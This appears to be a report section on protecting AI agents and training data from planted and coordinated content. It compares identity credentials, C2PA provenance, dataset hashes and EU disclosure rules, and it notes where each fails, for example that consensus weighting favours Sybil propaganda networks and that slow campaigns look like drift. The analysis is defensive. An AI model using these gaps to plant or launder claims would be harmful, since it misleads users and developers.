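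*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes an agent identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited delegation from a responsible human. The paper objects to schemes that have an outside issuer vouch for an agent's model, because someone who compromised the issuer could have it approve a substitute. The proposed system would detect a substitution by comparing the agent's current behaviour with its record. BAID instead checks the program directly, which would not detect an unchanged program that began behaving differently after reading planted text.

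Both proposals deal mainly with impersonation and responsibility. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost, so protection against a Sybil attack depends mainly on the link to a human. In BAID that link is public, and a website could use it to group all the agents registered to one owner. Anyone could also use it to see how many agents a person runs and perhaps what they do, which a personhood credential is designed to hide. Neither system is in general use. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues listed agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls for AI agents depend on.

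### What a verified person can be paid to post

In the hospital experiment, Tertulino and colleagues also let licensed hospitals submit false data. The identity check admitted these hospitals because their credentials were genuine. Taking the median of the admitted contributions limited the damage, because the check had kept out fake identities and left the dishonest hospitals in the minority. An AI system that reads reviews could also combine identity checks with caution about any one group of reviewers, but it would first need to know which reviewers belong to the same group.

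Personhood credentials would not stop real people from posting centrally scripted content, which Kunst and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda". They cite an investigation of LogiVote, a platform that writes a different comment for each supporter to post and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Even if every participant held a credential, the audience would still be wrong about how many people had formed the opinion for themselves. Credentials on the accounts of the marketing firm that charged $14 would not have made its invented research method real either.

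Kunst and colleagues would regulate the companies that coordinate posting rather than the people who post. They propose treating these companies as political action committees, which must disclose their finances in the United States, and giving researchers access to platform data. They acknowledge that coordination tools might also help ordinary citizens combine their influence against wealthier opponents, and disclosure would leave those citizens free to post. But because these rules are about politics, they would not apply to a restaurant owner who offers real diners a free dessert for a five-star review.

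## Recording and verifying where content came from

A credential can prove that an account belongs to a real person, but it doesn't show where that person got a claim. Provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed, can partly fill this gap. It can help a reader find out who published the content and whether anyone has altered it since, but it doesn't establish whether the content is true.

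A digital signature can show who signed a text and whether it has been changed since, but not whether it is true. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text but that anyone can check. Suppose the restaurant owner digitally signs a press release about winning a citywide award that does not exist. The check would confirm that the release came from the restaurant and had not been changed. If a rival had changed "best restaurant" to "worst restaurant", the check would fail. Similarly, a signed statement from Russia's defence ministry about the capture of Volnoye would pass the check even though, according to GDI, the capture had not happened.

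The signature does tell readers whose word they are relying on, which the owner's twenty reviews concealed.

### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for signed provenance records called content credentials. Each record, technically called a manifest, contains assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2026). Assertions are statements about a file, such as which program created it and what edits someone made. One assertion contains a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. The claim lists the assertions, and the signature covers the claim.

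To check the restaurant's press release, a program would:

1. confirm that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer it trusts;
2. compute the hash of the text again and compare it with the one in the manifest;
3. check the remaining assertions and show them to the reader.

If someone edits the release with compatible software, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one, so the file includes a record of its history. An editor may remove some assertions, such as where a photo was taken, but must leave a note that something is missing. The standard does not allow removing the list of edits or the hash.

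A valid credential can show that a certain camera or word processor signed a file without showing who was using it. Since January 2024, the standard has had a default list of trusted issuers, which is meant for certificates that belong to hardware and software. Readers can also choose to trust other certificates, such as those of particular newspapers. Leaving the user unidentified protects dissidents who need to publish anonymously, but it also means that twenty files with valid credentials may all come from one person. Ruling that out would take something like a personhood credential.

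The edit history also depends on cooperation, because a person can copy text into a new document and start a fresh history there. A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, which could help an agent work out which of several matching pages came first. However, it cannot prove that the text didn't exist earlier, so someone who copied an unsigned article and timestamped the copy could look like the original author.

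Under C2PA's principles, the standard should check only whether provenance data belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. It should not judge whether the data are good or bad, and C2PA does not present credentials as a test of truth. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* also notes that the system is not built to check facts.

### Web text without credentials

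Content credentials are optional for publishers. C2PA announced support for plain text in early 2026 as part of version 2.3, so almost all the text in older web archives must lack credentials.

Files can also lose their credentials, for example when a website deletes metadata from uploads. Under the standard, a program can find the lost manifest by searching an online store, using either an invisible watermark in the content or a fingerprint computed from it, which stays similar when the content changes slightly. A publisher can also keep the manifest outside the file from the start and have the web server point to it. C2PA recommends this for formats that cannot hold a manifest.

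Verifying the origin of text poses particular problems. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the description of a software library, lists three places to put a manifest: in invisible characters within the text, in a comment block, or in a web page's HTML. The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but retyping the text would remove them. The hash of a whole press release will not match the hash of a single paragraph from it, so an agent that sees only a search snippet could not verify a genuine quotation.

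Training data have a similar problem, because text extraction discards most of a page's code, probably including any credential stored there. A crawler would have to check the credential on the original page and save the result with the text.

A missing credential is not a sign that a page is false. An AI system that ignored all unsigned text would lose nearly the whole web, including most honest restaurant reviews. But if it gave signed and unsigned text equal weight, someone planting a claim could leave it unsigned. Credentials are more useful for publishers who sign everything. Once readers know that a newspaper signs all its articles, an unsigned one under its name is suspicious. That would help against cloned shops and counterfeit news sites, but not against a new site that nobody has heard of.

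### Hashes and dataset records

Developers can also keep provenance records for a whole training collection. Published hashes can already protect image datasets against people who buy expired domains and replace the images.

A hash does not protect against fake text that was already on a page when it was saved. Suppose the page's owner posts a fake review on 1 August, a crawler saves the page on the 10th, and the archive publishes a hash of it on the 20th. A developer who downloads the page in October will get the same hash. The match proves that the developer has exactly what the crawler saved, including the fake review.

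This limit applies to most text from the open web. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, points out that crawled datasets have no original, curated version to hash. Legitimate pages also change often, so a difference between two crawls is weak evidence of tampering.

Other records cover different points in the process:

| Record | What it can detect | What it misses |
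|---|---|---|
| Hash of each file | A change after someone computed the hash | Text planted earlier |
| Signature on a dataset | A forged or altered copy of the dataset | False text in the genuine one |
| Signed log of every change | Tampering inside the developer's own systems | Text that was false on arrival |
| Address and crawl date of each page | Which pages came from a site that investigators later expose | Sites that nobody has exposed |

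Recording where each document came from is probably the most useful of these measures against a coordinated campaign, because investigators often identify a network after crawlers have saved its pages. A developer with good records could find every document from the network's known domains and leave it out of the next model's training data. Copies on other sites would remain, and the current model would still have learned from the text.

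Addresses help much less with planted comments, because the attacker that Graf and colleagues describe doesn't own or run the pages where the comments appear. If the restaurant owner praised the food under a hundred cooking articles, a dataset's records would list a hundred innocent blogs. To trace the comments to one person, an investigator would need the blogs' own records of who posted them.

### Counting origins instead of pages

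An agent can use provenance even when none of its search results is signed. Suppose a user asks whether Russia has captured Volnoye, and the agent finds ten pages with the claim that it has. Four are on subdomains of news-pravda.com, five are on other sites and share the wording of one state news agency report, and one is the defence ministry's statement. If the other nine pages all derive from that statement, the agent has only one source for the claim.

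The agent could then tell the user that all ten pages repeat a claim by one side in the war and that it has found no independent confirmation. This would be more useful than ten footnotes, because few readers follow citations.

A program can easily check some signs that pages have a common origin, such as a shared domain, similar wording, or links back to an earlier article. Ownership is harder to check because registration records often hide the name of a domain's owner. A government agency had to investigate to connect the Pravda sites to TigerWeb. An agent could consult published lists of connected sites, but it would miss any domains the network added after the lists were published. It might also count reworded copies on unrelated domains as separate sources.

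Grouping can also throw away real evidence by combining independent sources. Two newspapers with the same owner, for example, may each have sent a reporter. All Reddit threads share a domain, so counting Reddit as one source would treat thousands of real customers as a single person, but counting every account separately would give the restaurant owner twenty votes. An agent could instead give each group a weight between one source and its full number of pages, with a lower weight the more the pages seem to depend on one another.

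Preferring primary sources would help agents check some claims. An agent that always looked up a company's customer-support number on the company's own website would avoid many planted numbers. But the best source depends on the question, and a restaurant's website that is good for checking opening hours is a poor guide to the quality of the food.

### Source labels and reliability ratings

Models respond to information about sources. In Schlichtkrull's test, correct warnings about a source worked better than refutations of its claims. But labels can also make a model too suspicious. In the test by Metales and colleagues, a label led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject true claims along with false ones.

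Blocking sources by name has a different weakness. Claims from a blocked site can move to sites that aren't on the list, as GDI's test with Claude suggested.

All such systems need someone to decide which sources are reliable. A company that sells ratings has an incentive to please its customers, and a government that sets them could mark its critics as unreliable. A new local newspaper may have no rating. If most AI companies bought the same list, one mistake in it would affect all their products.

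Even careful ratings can go out of date. Li and colleagues got different results for the same state media pages when they used outlet classifications from different years.

Ratings also usually apply to whole sites, so they work poorly for sites that mix content from different sources. Reddit hosts both a mechanic's advice and an advertiser's invented testimonial, and a respected newspaper may let readers comment. Some well-known news sites have linked to Pravda articles without explaining where the articles came from. A good rating for the news site would make claims from those articles look more reliable than they are.

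### Security agencies' advice on training data

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners is not legally binding. It recommends that organisations check hashes, sign each revision of their data, and keep a log of changes that nobody can alter undetected. It also suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign such a certificate for a dataset full of text from an undiscovered campaign.

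For crawled web pages, the agencies describe attempts to pick trustworthy domains as "ad-hoc and insufficient" and advise developers to rely on consensus. In their example, a developer accepts a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison many sites. This is sensible protection against someone who has bought a few expired domains.

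A rule that gives more weight to repeated claims could backfire in a Sybil attack, because it would favour a claim on dozens of Pravda sites over an accurate report in one local newspaper. The rule is safe only if the developer can count independent owners instead of websites.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. On its own, this may do little to weaken a backdoor with a hidden trigger, but it is more promising against a planted opinion if the added text contradicts that opinion.

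The guidance also covers data drift, the ordinary change in a system's incoming data over time. It treats slow changes as more likely to be drift and sudden ones as more likely to be an attack, so a propaganda network that published steadily for years would look like drift.

The guidance's strictest recommendation is that organisations without the resources to check crawled data should not use it until there are better ways to establish trust. Few developers of large language models could follow this, since open training collections come almost entirely from Common Crawl. The guidance would help a developer trace and remove content from a campaign that someone else had exposed, but would rarely help the developer discover one.

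### What the EU requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, even if the models are open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name each large public dataset they used and describe the rest. Those that ran their own crawlers must also name them, describe their behaviour and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

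The list could confirm that a known network was in the data. It combines subdomains, so the Pravda network's Danish, NATO and Trump sites would all count towards news-pravda.com. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive has an average of about 53 pages per host, while the network's English site had roughly 40,000 articles in Common Crawl by late 2025. In a crawl with a similar mix, the domain would very probably rank in the top tenth. It would be much less likely to appear on a small company's list of 1,000.

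A campaign spread over many small domains could stay off the list. For a crawl as large as Common Crawl's, the list might also contain up to four million domain names, with no indication of which ones share an owner. Readers of the summary couldn't detect twenty fake reviews on a large site, because it would name only the site.

The duty to list domains also doesn't apply to public datasets that other organisations compiled. A developer that relied on Common Crawl would name the dataset, link to it, and explain in general terms how it chose the parts it used. Outsiders could search the archive for a suspicious site but could not tell from the summary whether the site's pages had passed the developer's filters.

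The summary does not have to give the exact mix of sources. It places the total amount of text in one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so nobody could use it to calculate what share came from a campaign. It also doesn't have to cover documents that a system retrieves while answering, such as pages an agent reads during a search, although the Commission accepts that retrieved documents may have a significant influence.

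Developers can choose to disclose more. The Commission recommends that they answer requests about domains missing from the list, but the recommendation concerns copyrighted works, so someone investigating propaganda might get no answer.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, but the researchers note that many large companies had released updated models since that date.

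The five documents were scored against 242 criteria. The document for the Swiss Apertus models scored highest for transparency, at 92.9%, and the one for Phi-4 scored lowest, at 33.3%. In the Phi-4 document, the answer to a question about the data used was that Microsoft follows the law on personal information. The scores measure how clearly and fully a company completed the form, so a model with a perfect score could still have learned from planted text.

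Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August. The office can check whether a company has completed its summary correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

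Another EU rule requires companies to put machine-readable marks on what their AI systems generate, including text. The rule took effect on 2 August, but systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). More than 180 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice. One of them, OpenAI, uses C2PA credentials and a watermark called SynthID, and said in August that it would later extend its marking to text.

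Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also tell readers that it is AI-generated. A covert operator has little reason to obey, and could use a model that adds no marks. The marks would not show who was behind a page or whether its claims were true. For example, a human-written RT article copied unchanged would carry no mark, but an honest restaurant's menu might carry one if the restaurant had used a chatbot to tidy it up.
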